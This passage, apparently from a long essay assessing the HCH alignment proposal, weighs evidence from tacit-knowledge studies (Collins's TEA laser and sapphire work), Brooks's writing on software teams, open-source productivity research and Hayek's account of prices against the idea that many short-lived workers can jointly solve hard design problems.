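Critics of HCH therefore shouldn't rely on the claim that small teams do more disruptive work. Its reversal doesn't help proponents much either, since these teams consist of people with years of training who talk to one another. A more relevant finding by Wu and colleagues, which doesn't use the disputed index, is that the number of surprising combinations of distant fields rises with team size up to about eight or ten members and then falls. Wu and colleagues suggest that such combinations are more likely to get published when they come from a few people's own experience than when they have to be pieced together from many people's. This fits the difficulty a 15-minute worker has in seeing three passages together, though a correlation among published papers can't show that the cause is the same.

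### How much the replies restore

Proponents can answer that HCH's workers are educated adults. Copying someone with a doctorate gives every worker about 20 years of education, and copying specialists from several fields would cover more ground than any one person could. This solves the textbook problem if the copied person has already studied the textbook. But, as with Yudkowsky's workers who start from arithmetic, the difficulty remains for ideas the copied person hasn't learned, and harder problems are more likely to require such ideas. So this reply works, in both weak and strong HCH, for problems that existing experts could solve with enough time and no new concepts.

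Strong HCH can also keep a library of theorems, measurements and tested programs in its shared memory. Weak HCH can already use pointers to pass a growing record along a chain of sessions, so the main benefit of the library is that workers can find what others wrote on different branches. This makes it more plausible that strong HCH could imitate how a scientific community uses its finished results. It does less to show that the tree could imitate a scientist learning a new subject, because human scientists have had libraries for centuries and still spend years learning to use what is in them.

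If nobody runs the whole tree, it doesn't matter that workers spend 40 per cent of their time reading notes, or that some of them check 148,785 pairs of passages. The reply about the amount of work is right about that, but adding sessions doesn't give a worker more time in any one session.

Unlike the tree, a model in training keeps what it learns from one round to the next, so after enough rounds it may understand a subject that no worker had time to learn. But if it imitates the tree faithfully, it repeats the mistakes the tree made for lack of memory. If it does better than the tree, that counts in favour of the training method, and the argument from imitation doesn't explain the improvement.

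On balance, step 1 seems plausible for strong HCH with day-long sessions, at least in subjects like mathematics where people can use a result without understanding how someone reached it. It is doubtful for weak HCH with 15-minute sessions whenever the work needs new concepts. None of these replies makes step 1 plausible for low-bandwidth workers. Someone who sees 10 words at a time can use little of their education and can't read a page of the library, and extra copies of them don't fix that. The low-bandwidth version may still work, but only if people can write down explicit procedures for good thinking. People's ability to think well over a year is not much evidence that they can do this.

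## Whether experts can write down what they know

Low-bandwidth workers would need explicit procedures for nearly everything, but workers in every version of HCH must put some of their knowledge into words. A subquestion is a written instruction to a stranger, who can't watch the writer at work and, in weak HCH, can't ask what the writer meant. Scientists often try to pass on expertise in writing, and sociologists have studied some of these attempts closely.

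### Knowing more than we can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for what people know but can't put into words. He started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell" (*The tacit dimension*, 1966). One of his examples in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) is a cyclist who can balance but can't explain how, and may even have a wrong theory about it.

Polanyi thought the same was true of recognising faces. The British police had a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, from which a witness picked the closest matches. Even the finished picture was only one clue among others. When investigators showed the spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of a suspected accomplice, he hesitated, and he recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking.

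Polanyi thought that people rely on the details of a skill without attending to them, and that attending to them gets in the way. A batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball misses the stroke. Observers can list some of a skilled worker's movements, which may help with training, but a learner still has to find the knack of putting them together. So any instruction leaves something for learners to work out themselves. Polanyi thought this was true of every statement, since somebody has to understand it.

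If he was right, no subquestion can contain everything its reader needs. HCH can still work if the gaps are small enough for an intelligent reader to fill.

Harry Collins, a sociologist who has studied scientists at work since the early 1970s, thinks Polanyi's term covers three different things. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, separates them as follows:

- Relational tacit knowledge is what someone could describe but hasn't, perhaps because it is a secret or because they don't realise the other person needs it.
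- Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body, like balancing on a bicycle.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules of a language or the sense of how to ride a bicycle in traffic.

Relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge usually occur together, and they feel the same to someone who lacks them, because the way to get any of them is to spend time with people who have them. But Collins argues in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, while nobody can foresee how to make collective knowledge explicit.

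### A laser that nobody could build from the literature

Collins developed these ideas from a study of the TEA laser, a new gas laser that worked at much higher pressure than earlier ones. The hard part was passing an even electrical discharge through the gas without creating an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory first did it in 1968, kept it secret for two years, and announced it early in 1970. The laser was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

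*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports on seven British laboratories that, by the summer of 1971, had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Collins interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped pass the technique to Britain. Most of the British scientists first heard about the laser from a short note in *New Scientist*. A more detailed journal article followed in June 1970, and about 13 papers citing it appeared every three months. Some laboratories also had unpublished drafts and internal reports.

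Nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges with a laboratory that already had a working laser. Collins mapped 12 such links, four of which involved somebody moving for a long period. Even after a visit, an attempt often failed, and more visits and calls followed.

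Scientists caused some of the difficulty deliberately. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to show that you have done something but never enough for anyone else to do it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Copies of one person who share a goal would have no reason to withhold information like this.

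Secrecy doesn't explain everything, though, because the people who had working lasers didn't fully understand them. One told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how they worked. Another laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes. The equations didn't show how precise the shape had to be, but the laboratory gave the impression that it had to be very exact, and one group that received the equations couldn't make the electrodes at all. But another British laboratory succeeded with electrodes filed roughly into shape using templates, and an American one succeeded with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

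Collins gave a similar example in Physics Today's *Q&A*. Someone working from a circuit diagram naturally puts the heavy capacitor on the bench, but then the wire to the top electrode is too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory would have built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

Collins also found that nobody could pass on the skill without having built a working laser. Two people told him about failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but hadn't built one. This is a problem for the argument from imitation, in which a worker carries messages between colleagues on different branches without having done either one's work. But an HCH worker can pass along a pointer to the full notes, so less gets lost than in a second-hand explanation of a design.

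The study has limits as evidence against HCH. Two laboratories outside Canada were at most six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version of the laser, so scientists could make most of the progress toward it without being shown how. Collins also warned that he had picked a field unusually well suited to his argument. It was so new that scientists hadn't learned its tacit skills during their training, and because it was experimental, those skills were easy to see. He believed that theoretical science has tacit knowledge too, but said he didn't know how to study it directly.

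### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

The other case Collins followed involved less secrecy. A material's quality factor, or Q, is higher the more slowly its vibrations die away. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University had reported a Q of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a high Q, so several Western groups tried to repeat the measurement. Until the summer of 1999, none of them got above about 50 million.

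*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes how a group in Glasgow eventually learned to measure how slowly vibrations fade in a small sapphire crystal. The group hung the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, set it vibrating, and timed the fade. A slower fade gave a higher reading, so the reading came out too low if any energy leaked into the thread. The group spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Chekhov then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high reading.

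The Glasgow group then spent three weeks with a crystal Chekhov had left them, trying 20 ways of hanging it, and reached a Q of only 20 million. Chekhov then checked his notebooks and found that this crystal wasn't as good as he had told them. They kept going because a week working beside him had convinced them that he was careful and honest. In June 1999 he came back with another crystal, and after 90 hours in the laboratory over a week, they measured a Q of more than 100 million.

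They learned from watching Chekhov to replace steel wire with fine silk thread and to hang the crystal from a much shorter length of it. They greased the thread with lard, or by running it behind someone's ear, which worked well only for people with the right kind of skin. They used a poorer vacuum for trial runs, which halved the two and a half hours of pumping. Above all, they learned patience. They had been inclined to accept a low reading when several runs repeated it, whereas Chekhov would make tiny adjustments for days before he believed it.

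Some of this was already in print. A book by the Moscow physicists mentions a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touches the crystal. It also includes a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, but a reader could take the drawing as schematic. Collins calls this mismatched salience. A difficult experiment has an indefinite number of details that might matter, and the writer and reader pay attention to different ones. A longer description wouldn't necessarily help, because the reader still wouldn't know which details were important.

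Collins suggests a remedy that can be written down. He thinks scientists should report how hard a result was to get, for example that it took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that it now takes about seven runs on each new sample. HCH could easily do the same by adding a sentence about difficulty to the subquestion. Without it, a worker who gets nowhere in 15 minutes can't tell an impossible task from one that usually takes 165 attempts.

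### Methods sections that were not enough

A project that ran from 2013 to 2020 set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers on cancer biology. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team couldn't design a complete procedure for any of the experiments from the paper alone. Even the clearest papers left out details such as catalogue numbers for materials or how densely the cells should be growing.

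The team asked the original researchers for the missing details. They got very or extremely helpful replies for 41 per cent of the experiments, and no help or no reply for 32 per cent. One researcher replied that "a standard procedure was used", and may have thought that was a complete answer.

Outside experts reviewed the procedures before Errington and colleagues began the experiments. Of the 76 experiments the team started, 51 still needed changes, and the team could fully make those changes in only 21. They completed 50 experiments. They point out that some failures may mean the original finding was wrong, so not all of this is evidence about tacit knowledge.

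Many of the missing details would have fitted in one line, and the people who needed them knew what to ask. HCH can deal with gaps like these. A worker who receives an incomplete subquestion can reply that they need to know the type of cell, and the worker above can ask again with that information added. This uses another of the 20 subquestions and part of a 15-minute session, but it needs no contact beyond what weak HCH allows. Asking again doesn't work for the silk thread or the banister rail, because nobody knew there was a question to ask.

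Better instructions do not remove all the variation either. *Assay optimisation and technology transfer for multi-site immuno-monitoring in vaccine trials* describes laboratories that ran the same tests on frozen blood cells from the same three donors. They followed the same written procedures and ordered their materials centrally, but their results differed noticeably, especially when the immune response was weak. Some of this variation may be measurement error, which text-based work doesn't have.

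People can also make tacit knowledge explicit by trying to repeat each other's work. For *Replication after Collins* (2026), Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues spent time with psychologists replicating earlier studies, and found that the process forced the psychologists to think about the role of skill and judgement in their field. Testing a manual on many people before copying anyone would serve a similar purpose in HCH.

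### Novices with an AI model to ask

Readers can't ask a journal article questions, so perhaps people would learn more from written advice if they could reply to it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a relevant randomised trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of biology tasks in a real laboratory without human guidance. Everyone could search the internet, and about half could also use leading AI models.

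Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without, which is not a significant difference. People with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps, and Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the data are also consistent with no benefit. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

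Both groups rated online video as more helpful than any single AI model, as one would expect if much of the skill is easier to show than to describe. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less than they first believed, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The trial is weak evidence about HCH, partly because the models sometimes gave wrong advice, so it doesn't isolate what words can convey. The models also date from mid-2025, and newer ones might well do better. But the novices could ask as many follow-up questions as they liked, which a worker in weak HCH can't, and they still often didn't know what to ask or how to tell a bad answer from a good one.

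### What copies would already share

HCH handles text, so it doesn't matter that nobody can describe how to balance a bicycle or grease a thread. More importantly, unlike in a human institution, the person who reads a subquestion is a copy of the person who wrote it. They use language the same way and share the same schooling and habits, including habits neither has noticed. Copying someone therefore passes on all three of Collins's kinds of knowledge, as far as that person had them when copied.

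The sapphire case suggests that a shared background isn't always enough. Collins thought that the Moscow and Glasgow physicists already shared a "language of science", and that what Glasgow lacked was mostly knowledge that had gone unsaid or unnoticed. But copies share far more than two physicists do. Suppose an instruction leaves ten choices unstated. A reader with an 80 per cent chance of guessing each one correctly has about an 11 per cent chance of getting all ten right, while a copy with a 98 per cent chance on each has about an 82 per cent chance. With 30 unstated choices, the copy's chance falls to about 55 per cent.

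Abundant labour can make up for some wrong guesses. If each of the ten choices has two options, there are 1,024 combinations, and a tree can find the right one by trying them all, as long as somebody can recognise it. That is easy when the result is a working laser or a proof that a computer can check, but much harder when it is advice about what customers want.

The gap in knowledge between writer and reader is also small in HCH, because the writer has worked on the question for at most 15 minutes, whereas Chekhov had years of experience to pass on. But the gap grows with each level of the tree. A worker three levels down hasn't seen the reasons for asking that built up over three sessions, and each writer above them chose what to leave out without knowing what the workers below would need.

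Copies also misread things in the same way. If a writer doesn't notice that a phrase is ambiguous, the reader may not notice either and may settle on the same meaning, which helps when that is what the writer meant. But if the top worker has misunderstood what the user wanted, the copies below probably won't catch the mistake. The Glasgow group, by contrast, learned from Chekhov because he did things they wouldn't have thought of doing.

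Collective knowledge is the least certain of the three, because a field's members keep adjusting what its terms mean by talking to one another. A tree that worked on a problem for millions of sessions would need new terms too. In weak HCH, two branches could come to use the same new word differently, and nobody would be able to compare the two uses. Strong HCH could keep a glossary in the shared memory, but by Polanyi's argument, a definition helps only readers who can work out how to apply it.

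Dai argues that splitting up a translation task can cut people off from what they know, and the same applies to recognising faces. Every copy of a person can recognise the same faces, but not from a chin alone. The police file split faces into features, which gave a useful clue but was not enough for recognition.

The final model might pick up some tacit knowledge without anyone writing it down. Collins thinks people acquire some abilities, such as speaking their native language correctly, only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Training a model on thousands of examples of what a person did is closer to an apprenticeship than to reading a manual. But the examples would come from 15-minute sessions, so the model could learn only the kinds of judgement a person can use in that time.

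## Whether a good design needs one mind that holds the whole

Even if every worker in HCH understood their subquestion perfectly, the answers might not fit together, because each worker would have made small decisions in their own way. Frederick Brooks met this problem when he managed the development of IBM's Operating System/360 in the 1960s. The project took roughly 5,000 person-years and employed more than 1,000 people at its peak. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) argued that adding people often slows a software project down, and that a good design has to come from one mind or from very few minds that agree. HCH uses enormous numbers of workers, none of whom sees the whole, so it looks like exactly what he warned against.

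### Why extra people can slow a project down

Brooks thought ten people could do in one month what one person does in ten only on tasks like picking cotton, which people can share out without talking to one another. Managers often assume the same of other jobs when they estimate them in man-months. Some tasks can't be divided at all because their steps have to happen in order, as in much debugging. Brooks compared these to pregnancy, which takes nine months and can't be shared among several women. People can divide most other programming work, but dividing it takes extra time. Someone on the project has to teach each newcomer the technology, the goals, the strategy and the plan of work, and people whose parts depend on one another have to talk.

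He gives the example of three people who have four months for a job that needs 12 months of labour. The first quarter of the work takes them two months instead of one, which leaves nine months of labour and two months on the calendar. The manager adds two people. One of the original three spends a month teaching them, so only two people make progress that month, and seven months of labour remain at the end of it. The five people then need another 1.4 months, so they miss the deadline but finish more than two weeks before the original three would have. Adding people fails to save time only if dividing the work again and testing it more takes at least three extra months of labour. Brooks thought this extra work would make the product just as late as if the manager had added nobody.

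He summed this up as Brooks's law, "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", and said that he was "oversimplifying outrageously". In the 1995 edition of *The Mythical Man-Month*, he discussed two models of the law. Abdel-Hamid and Madnick concluded that adding people to a late project always makes it more expensive but doesn't always make it later, and that adding them early is much safer. Stutzke got a similar result, and checked his model against a real project that doubled its staff after a delay and still met its original date. Brooks kept the law as a rule of thumb. He also cited Barry Boehm's data on about 63 projects, hardly any of which succeeded in less than three quarters of the time that Boehm's formula gives as the cheapest schedule. For a job of 1,000 man-months, the formula gives 25 months, so even a huge staff would need about 19.

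Copying means HCH doesn't have to teach newcomers the technology, but nobody can teach them the strategy and plan for a particular problem before copying, because the plan doesn't exist yet. Growth also strains a human project's informal channels of communication, which weak HCH doesn't have. The book's notes, in O'Reilly's *Notes and References*, include an estimate by V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Laboratories that a large project can add about 30 per cent to its staff each year before this strain begins.

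### What the missing conversations carry

If everyone on a project has to coordinate with everyone else, *n* people form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten people form 45 pairs and 50 people form 1,225. In a tree, everyone except the person at the top has one link upwards, so 50 people need only 49 links. The HCH tree of 8,421 sessions has 8,420 links, but if that many people all talked to one another, they would have about 35 million. HCH avoids this growth by forbidding almost all of these conversations, so it loses the information they would have carried.

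Counting every pair of people exaggerates the loss, since most pairs on a large project have little to say to each other. Brooks agreed that dividing the work reduces the need to talk, and that lines of authority should form a tree because nobody can serve two masters. But he thought the tree was a "barely passable approximation" to the network of people who need to talk to each other. Organisations set up committees and task forces to fill the gaps.

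One of his examples is a programmer who makes a rarely used function slower to get around a difficulty. This seems harmless because, according to the statistics, ordinary programs hardly ever call it. But a colleague is designing a major part of the system that needs the function to be fast. Both have done sensible work on their own parts. In weak HCH, only a worker above both could notice the conflict, and only if both answers mentioned speed, which the programmer had no reason to do.

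The OS/360 team tried to prevent such conflicts by giving every programmer a workbook with all the project's documents, much like the shared memory in strong HCH. Within six months the workbook was five feet thick, and about 150 pages of it changed each day. At 300 words a page, reading one day's changes would take three hours, or 12 of HCH's sessions. The team switched to microfiche and sent out summaries of the changes. Brooks still recommended meetings and hundreds of telephone calls, because people needed them to interpret the documents the same way.

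### Conceptual integrity

Brooks cared even more about what he called conceptual integrity, which a design has when it reflects one consistent set of ideas. He preferred a system that lacked some useful features to one with many good ideas that don't fit together. Someone who has learned one part of a consistent system can guess how the next part works. *Mythical Man Month* (2026), an essay on the book, describes some of it as outdated but suggests that conceptual integrity may be its most enduring lesson.

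Brooks learned this partly from a mistake. The manager of the OS/360 architecture group said his ten good people could write the specifications in ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. Another manager had 150 people who would otherwise be idle, and he promised to finish on time. Brooks gave the job to the 150. They also finished three months late, the specifications were much worse, and he estimated that the lack of conceptual integrity added a year to debugging. This is one manager's recollection of one project, and nobody knows how the ten would have done.

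His main remedy was to separate architecture, which is everything the user needs to know about a product, from implementation, which is how it works inside. A clock's architecture is its face, hands and winding knob, and a child who has learned to read a wristwatch can also read a church tower clock. A few architects can decide what the user sees while many others work out how to provide it. IBM built about nine models of its System/360 computer to a single architecture. About ten people contributed ideas to the manual, but only two wrote it, because writing it involved many decisions that were too small to debate but had to be consistent.

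Brooks also liked Harlan Mills's proposal to organise programmers like a surgical team. One chief programmer designs the program and writes the code. A less experienced copilot knows the whole program and criticises the design, and eight others handle testing, tools, documents and administration. A project of 200 people could then have 20 teams, and only the 20 chief programmers would have to agree on the design, which reduces the number of pairs who must agree from 19,900 to 190. Brooks knew of one small test of such a team, which went extremely well.

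### Who could be the architect in HCH

In some ways, HCH suits the surgical team. Mills's plan depends on finding very good chief programmers, and Brooks cites a study in which the best of a group of experienced programmers were about ten times as productive as the worst. HCH could use as many copies of the best one as needed. But the chief programmer and copilot also know the whole design and all the code, and no HCH worker could learn all that in 15 minutes.

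The worker at the top is the obvious candidate for architect, but has 45 seconds for each subquestion. That may be enough time to divide the problem, but not to decide what each part must supply to the others and resolve conflicts between the answers that come back.

Many short-lived workers might be able to share the job of holding the whole design in mind. Brooks praises Reims cathedral for its unity, though eight generations of builders worked on it. Jean d'Orbais is thought to have conceived the plan, and his successors gave up some of their own ideas to keep to it. Copies of one person should find this easier because they have the same taste, which brings them close to Brooks's "agreeing resonant minds". But the builders at Reims could see what had already been built, while a worker can't tell from shared taste alone what a copy on another branch has decided. If two copies working separately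 made the same choice 99 times in 100, they would still disagree on about ten of every 1,000 small decisions.

In the 1995 edition, Brooks describes an arrangement much closer to HCH. When a product is too large for one architect, a master architect divides it into subsystems, each with its own architect, who can divide it again. The boundaries should go where the connections between parts are fewest and easiest to define. Brooks thought this tree could extend as far as necessary. But the master architect needs to know a lot about the product to find those boundaries, and stays in the job as the lower architects report back. Brooks had also come to reject the idea that a project could settle its architecture first and then build it, since people often discover while building that some feature makes the product too slow. An HCH worker can revise a split after seeing the answers, but has to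 do so within the same session or pass the problem on in notes.

### Open-source projects and team size

Open-source software projects keep a public record of who changed what, so researchers can test whether larger teams produce more per person, but two such studies reached opposite conclusions. *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum* (Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi, 2014) measures output in commits, the batches of changes that developers submit, and finds that doubling the number of active developers typically multiplied output by about 2.5. *From Aristotle to Ringelmann* (Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, 2015) finds that output per developer fell as teams grew.

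| | Sornette and colleagues | Scholtes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 164, with 5 to 1,678 contributors | 58 popular ones, with more than 50 active developers |
| Who counts as the team | Anyone who committed in the same five days | Anyone who committed in the past 295 days |
| Output | Number of commits | Size of the changes to the text, as well as commits |
| Result | Total output grows as team size to the power 4/3 | Size of changes per team member falls as team size to the power −0.86 |

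Part of the disagreement comes from how studies measure output. Scholtes and colleagues showed that commits vary greatly in size. They argued that developers in larger teams probably submit smaller ones, so counting commits would make large teams look more productive than they are. This can't be the whole explanation, because they found that productivity fell as teams grew even when they counted commits.

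The definition of a team probably matters more. Suppose the same ten people work on a project all year, and each is equally likely to make any given commit. Five commits in a quiet week will typically come from about four of them, and 20 commits in a busy week from about nine. The number of active developers has roughly doubled and output has quadrupled, although nobody joined the team or became more productive by working with others. Counting only people who committed in a given week can therefore create the effect that Sornette and colleagues found. The 295-day definition has the opposite weakness, since it includes people who made one small contribution months ago and may never return.

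The samples differ too. Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, point out that the gain in the 2014 data shrank as groups grew and had roughly disappeared by 30 to 50 active developers, while the other researchers studied only large projects. They also object to using averages. In open-source projects a few people do most of the work, and if the differences are extreme enough, the average never stabilizes however much data you collect. Larger groups are then more likely to include one of these people, which could explain why output grows faster than the group. But this explains only part of the gain for the Apache web server, the example that Sornette and colleagues present in most detail. Their formula for this effect predicts that output grows as group size to the power 1.09, but they measured an exponent of 1.5.

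Later tests mostly suggest that productivity per person falls as teams grow. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022) applies eight measures of productivity to 201 projects, sampled across a range of team sizes. On six measures, output per person was highest for a team of one, and on the other two there was some evidence that the best size was seven or 19. However, *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes a study by Murić and colleagues of projects with fewer than 20 contributors, in which output grew faster than the team. It also describes research that found higher productivity when a few developers did most of the work and others helped occasionally, much as in a surgical team.

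Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!... I did it again*, checked how much such findings depend on the software that extracts the data. They repeated three published studies, including the test on 201 projects, with four extraction tools. Two of the three conclusions held with every tool, but the third changed depending on the tool. I therefore trust the direction of these results more than the exact numbers.

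None of this tests Brooks's law, which is about adding people to a project that is already late. Total output can also rise while output per person falls. If output per member is proportional to team size to the power −0.86, doubling the team still raises total output by about 10 per cent, and Shah's argument for very large trees needs only a small gain of this kind at each step.

Sornette and colleagues offer two explanations for the gains they found, and HCH would have trouble benefiting from either. The first is that developers prompt one another to do more, for example when somebody fixes a mistake in a colleague's code, and weak HCH allows very little of this. The second is the chance of recruiting somebody exceptional, but an extra copy is no more talented than the last, though it might have a lucky idea. Commits and changed characters measure how much people wrote, so these studies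 provide little evidence about conceptual integrity. The developers could also read all the code whenever they liked.

### A design that every worker can look up

Defenders of HCH can reply that one mind needs to hold the whole design only while writing the architecture. After that, every worker can consult the architecture, either in the shared memory of strong HCH or because the person studied it before being copied. Brooks would probably have doubted this in 1975. The computer scientist David Parnas had proposed that programmers should see precise descriptions of how the parts connect, but not how other people's parts work inside, and Brooks thought that relying on perfect descriptions was a recipe for disaster. In *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years*, Brooks (1995) wrote that "Parnas was right, and I was wrong". He had decided that hiding the details was the only way to raise the level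 of software design, though he still thought either method could end in disaster.

Parnas describes a class that worked this way in *Modularization by Information Hiding*. He divided a program into five parts and the class into five groups of four. Each student wrote one part from a shared specification, which gave four versions of every part and 4⁵ = 1,024 possible programs. The class tested 25 of these and got them all to work. This is good evidence that people can build parts separately if the specification is good. But Parnas had already chosen the five parts and their boundaries, and the program was small enough for each part to be one student's assignment.

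HCH could use its plentiful labour to check a specification in the same way, by having many workers build each part and trying the combinations. When two versions of a part don't work with the same neighbours, the specification has probably left something open. Brooks saw a similar benefit in building several System/360 models at once. When a machine doesn't match its manual, people usually change the manual because that is cheaper, but with several models under construction it was often cheaper to correct the machine that was wrong. Checking a specification this way works only where somebody can test the result, as they can with a program.

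The System/360 architects also had to stay involved after writing the manual. They met the people building the machines for half a day every week, and the same group attended for months, so nobody needed catching up. Once a year they spent about two weeks settling some 200 leftover questions. Brooks wanted puzzled builders to telephone the architect instead of guessing, and had the architects log every answer and circulate the logs weekly. Strong HCH could keep such a log, and a worker could ask a copy of the architect. But a copy made before the architect finished the design would know the design only from the documents.

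In Brooks's experience, documents often weren't enough to hand a project to a new team. He had watched about half a dozen attempts to move projects between laboratories. In every case the new team in effect started again, despite having good documentation, some well-advanced designs and a few people from the old team. He blamed the break-up of the old team, which had learned to work together. This is a small sample, and new teams may also start again out of pride, which copies of the original designer would have less reason to do.

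The defenders' reply also requires somebody to write an architecture for each new problem. If people write it outside the tree, they have done the part of the work that Brooks considered most important. If a long chain of workers writes it inside the tree, the reply depends on step 1 of the argument from imitation.

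## Whether order can arise when nobody understands the whole

Nobody designs a market economy, yet millions of people in it coordinate their work while knowing very little about what the others are doing. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that prices make this possible by giving each person the information they need to adjust to everyone else. Markets are therefore strong evidence that a group can do very complicated things without anyone understanding the whole.

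Hayek, arguing against central planning, granted that a panel of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But people also need to know about particular times and places, such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to leave half empty. This knowledge is scattered among many people and changes daily. Officials who turn it into statistics have to lump together things that differ in location and quality, which loses details that matter. Hayek therefore wanted the "man on the spot" to decide. That person still has to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek used the example of tin to show how little he needs to know.

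### What a user of tin needs to know

1. A mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin. Only a few people know which of these has happened.
2. Those people buy tin elsewhere or move it to the new use, and its price rises.
3. A manufacturer far away, who makes cans, sees that tin costs more. The manufacturer uses a thinner coating or switches to another material.
4. The other material becomes scarcer and its price rises too, so the people who use it start to economise, and so on to the substitutes for that material.

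The can maker learns only the new price of tin, and combines it with what they already know about their own factory. They don't need to know who needs tin more or who else is cutting back, and Hayek stressed that it makes no difference to them whether tin is scarce because a mine closed or because a new use appeared. Tens of thousands of people use less tin, although nobody has ordered them to and perhaps only a handful know the cause. Hayek didn't think they would adjust perfectly, and said prices work less well when they rarely change.

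Like the can maker, a worker in HCH can do something useful while seeing little of the whole. But the can maker also makes the decision, whereas HCH leaves the final decision to the worker at the top, which makes HCH more like the planning board Hayek attacked than like a market. An economy also doesn't answer a question that somebody has asked. Prices determine how much tin each factory gets, but somebody inside the factory still has to know how to make a can.

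### How small the messages can be

Economists later asked whether any other system could do what prices do with less communication. *Communication in Economic Mechanisms* (Segal, 2006) describes the main results, which Leonid Hurwicz and the team of Mount and Reiter published in the 1970s. They studied economies in which people can divide goods as finely as they like and prefer a mixture of goods to an extreme. An allocation is efficient if no change would help one person without hurting another.

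In one model, an announcer proposes an allocation, and each person accepts or rejects it after looking only at their own part. The announcement must contain enough information that everyone's acceptance proves the allocation is efficient. Mount and Reiter showed that announcements based on competitive prices need the fewest numbers. *Comparing finite mechanisms* (Hurwicz and Marschak, 2003) describes such an announcement as a proposed trade for each trader and a price for every good except one, which serves as the unit of account. With 100 traders and 10 goods, that takes 900 numbers, nine prices plus nine quantities for each of 99 traders. The remaining quantities can be calculated from these. By comparison, a complete description of one trader's preferences could take infinitely many numbers.

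This result depends on some technical conditions. The theorem has to rule out packing several numbers into one, because somebody could otherwise send any amount of information as a single number. For example, alternating the digits of 0.12 and 0.34 gives 0.1324. There are several ways to do this. Walker, in *On the informational size of message spaces*, showed that the result is true under some definitions of informational efficiency and false under others, though it holds under the one he found most appealing. The theorem is also about checking an allocation that somebody has already found, while buyers and sellers in real markets have to find the prices by trial and error.

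### Two hours on a telescope

Prices work less well when things are valuable only in combination. Suppose Ann and Bob are astronomers at one observatory. Both are honest and want the observatory to do the best science it can. Two hours are free on the telescope tonight. Ann's observation needs both hours and is worth 10, and a single hour is worth nothing to her. If Bob's observation also needs both hours and is worth 6, a price of 4 an hour works. Ann pays 8 for both hours because her observation is worth 10, and Bob declines because his is worth only 6.

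Now suppose Bob needs only one hour, and either will do. The best plan is still to give Ann both hours, because her observation is worth 10 and his is worth 6. But Bob will want an hour unless each one costs at least 6, and at those prices Ann would have to pay at least 12, which is more than her observation is worth. So no pair of hourly prices leads to the best plan.

The observatory needs to price bundles of hours, and to price them differently for each astronomer. It could charge Ann 8 for both hours and nothing for one, and charge Bob 8 for both and 7 for one. Ann would then take both hours and Bob would take none. The observatory couldn't collect more by dividing the hours differently, since selling them one hour each would bring in only 7.

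Two items make three possible bundles, and *L* items make 2ᴸ − 1, which is 1,023 for ten items and more than a billion for 30. Nisan and Segal (2006) proved in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that if buyers may value bundles in any way they like, any procedure that always finds the best division between two buyers has to communicate at least as much as one buyer's complete list of values. That list has one value for each bundle. The messages in any such procedure also contain enough information to calculate supporting prices. Both results hold even if everyone tells the truth.

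Accepting a worse division doesn't always reduce communication to a practical amount. If two buyers bid for everything as a single lot and the higher bidder takes it all, they are sure to get at least half of the greatest possible value. To guarantee more than half with 40 items, they would have to send about 138 billion bits in the worst case, which Nisan and Segal estimate would take 164 years of continuous typing. Nisan and Segal also found patterns of values for which the average amount of communication grows exponentially with the number of items, but they don't claim that those patterns are realistic. They want auction designers to say which kinds of preferences their designs can handle. Some kinds require much less communication.

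| How people value the items | What they have to communicate |
|---|---|
| Divisible goods in a well-behaved economy | One price per good, and the proposed trades |
| Items that can replace one another | One price per item |
| Identical items, if nearly the best division will do | An amount that grows with the logarithm of the number of items |
| Items that each add less value the more a buyer already has | An exponential amount for the best division, but one number per buyer and item for at least half the value |
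| Items that may be worth much more together | A price for every bundle |

Tin and most of the materials that go into a car belong near the top of this table. The design problems Byrnes described belong at the bottom, since a cheaper laser may be worth having only with a different algorithm, and the algorithm only with a particular chip. The success of markets is therefore good evidence about producing things in quantity and sharing out resources, but weak evidence about design problems whose parts interact strongly.

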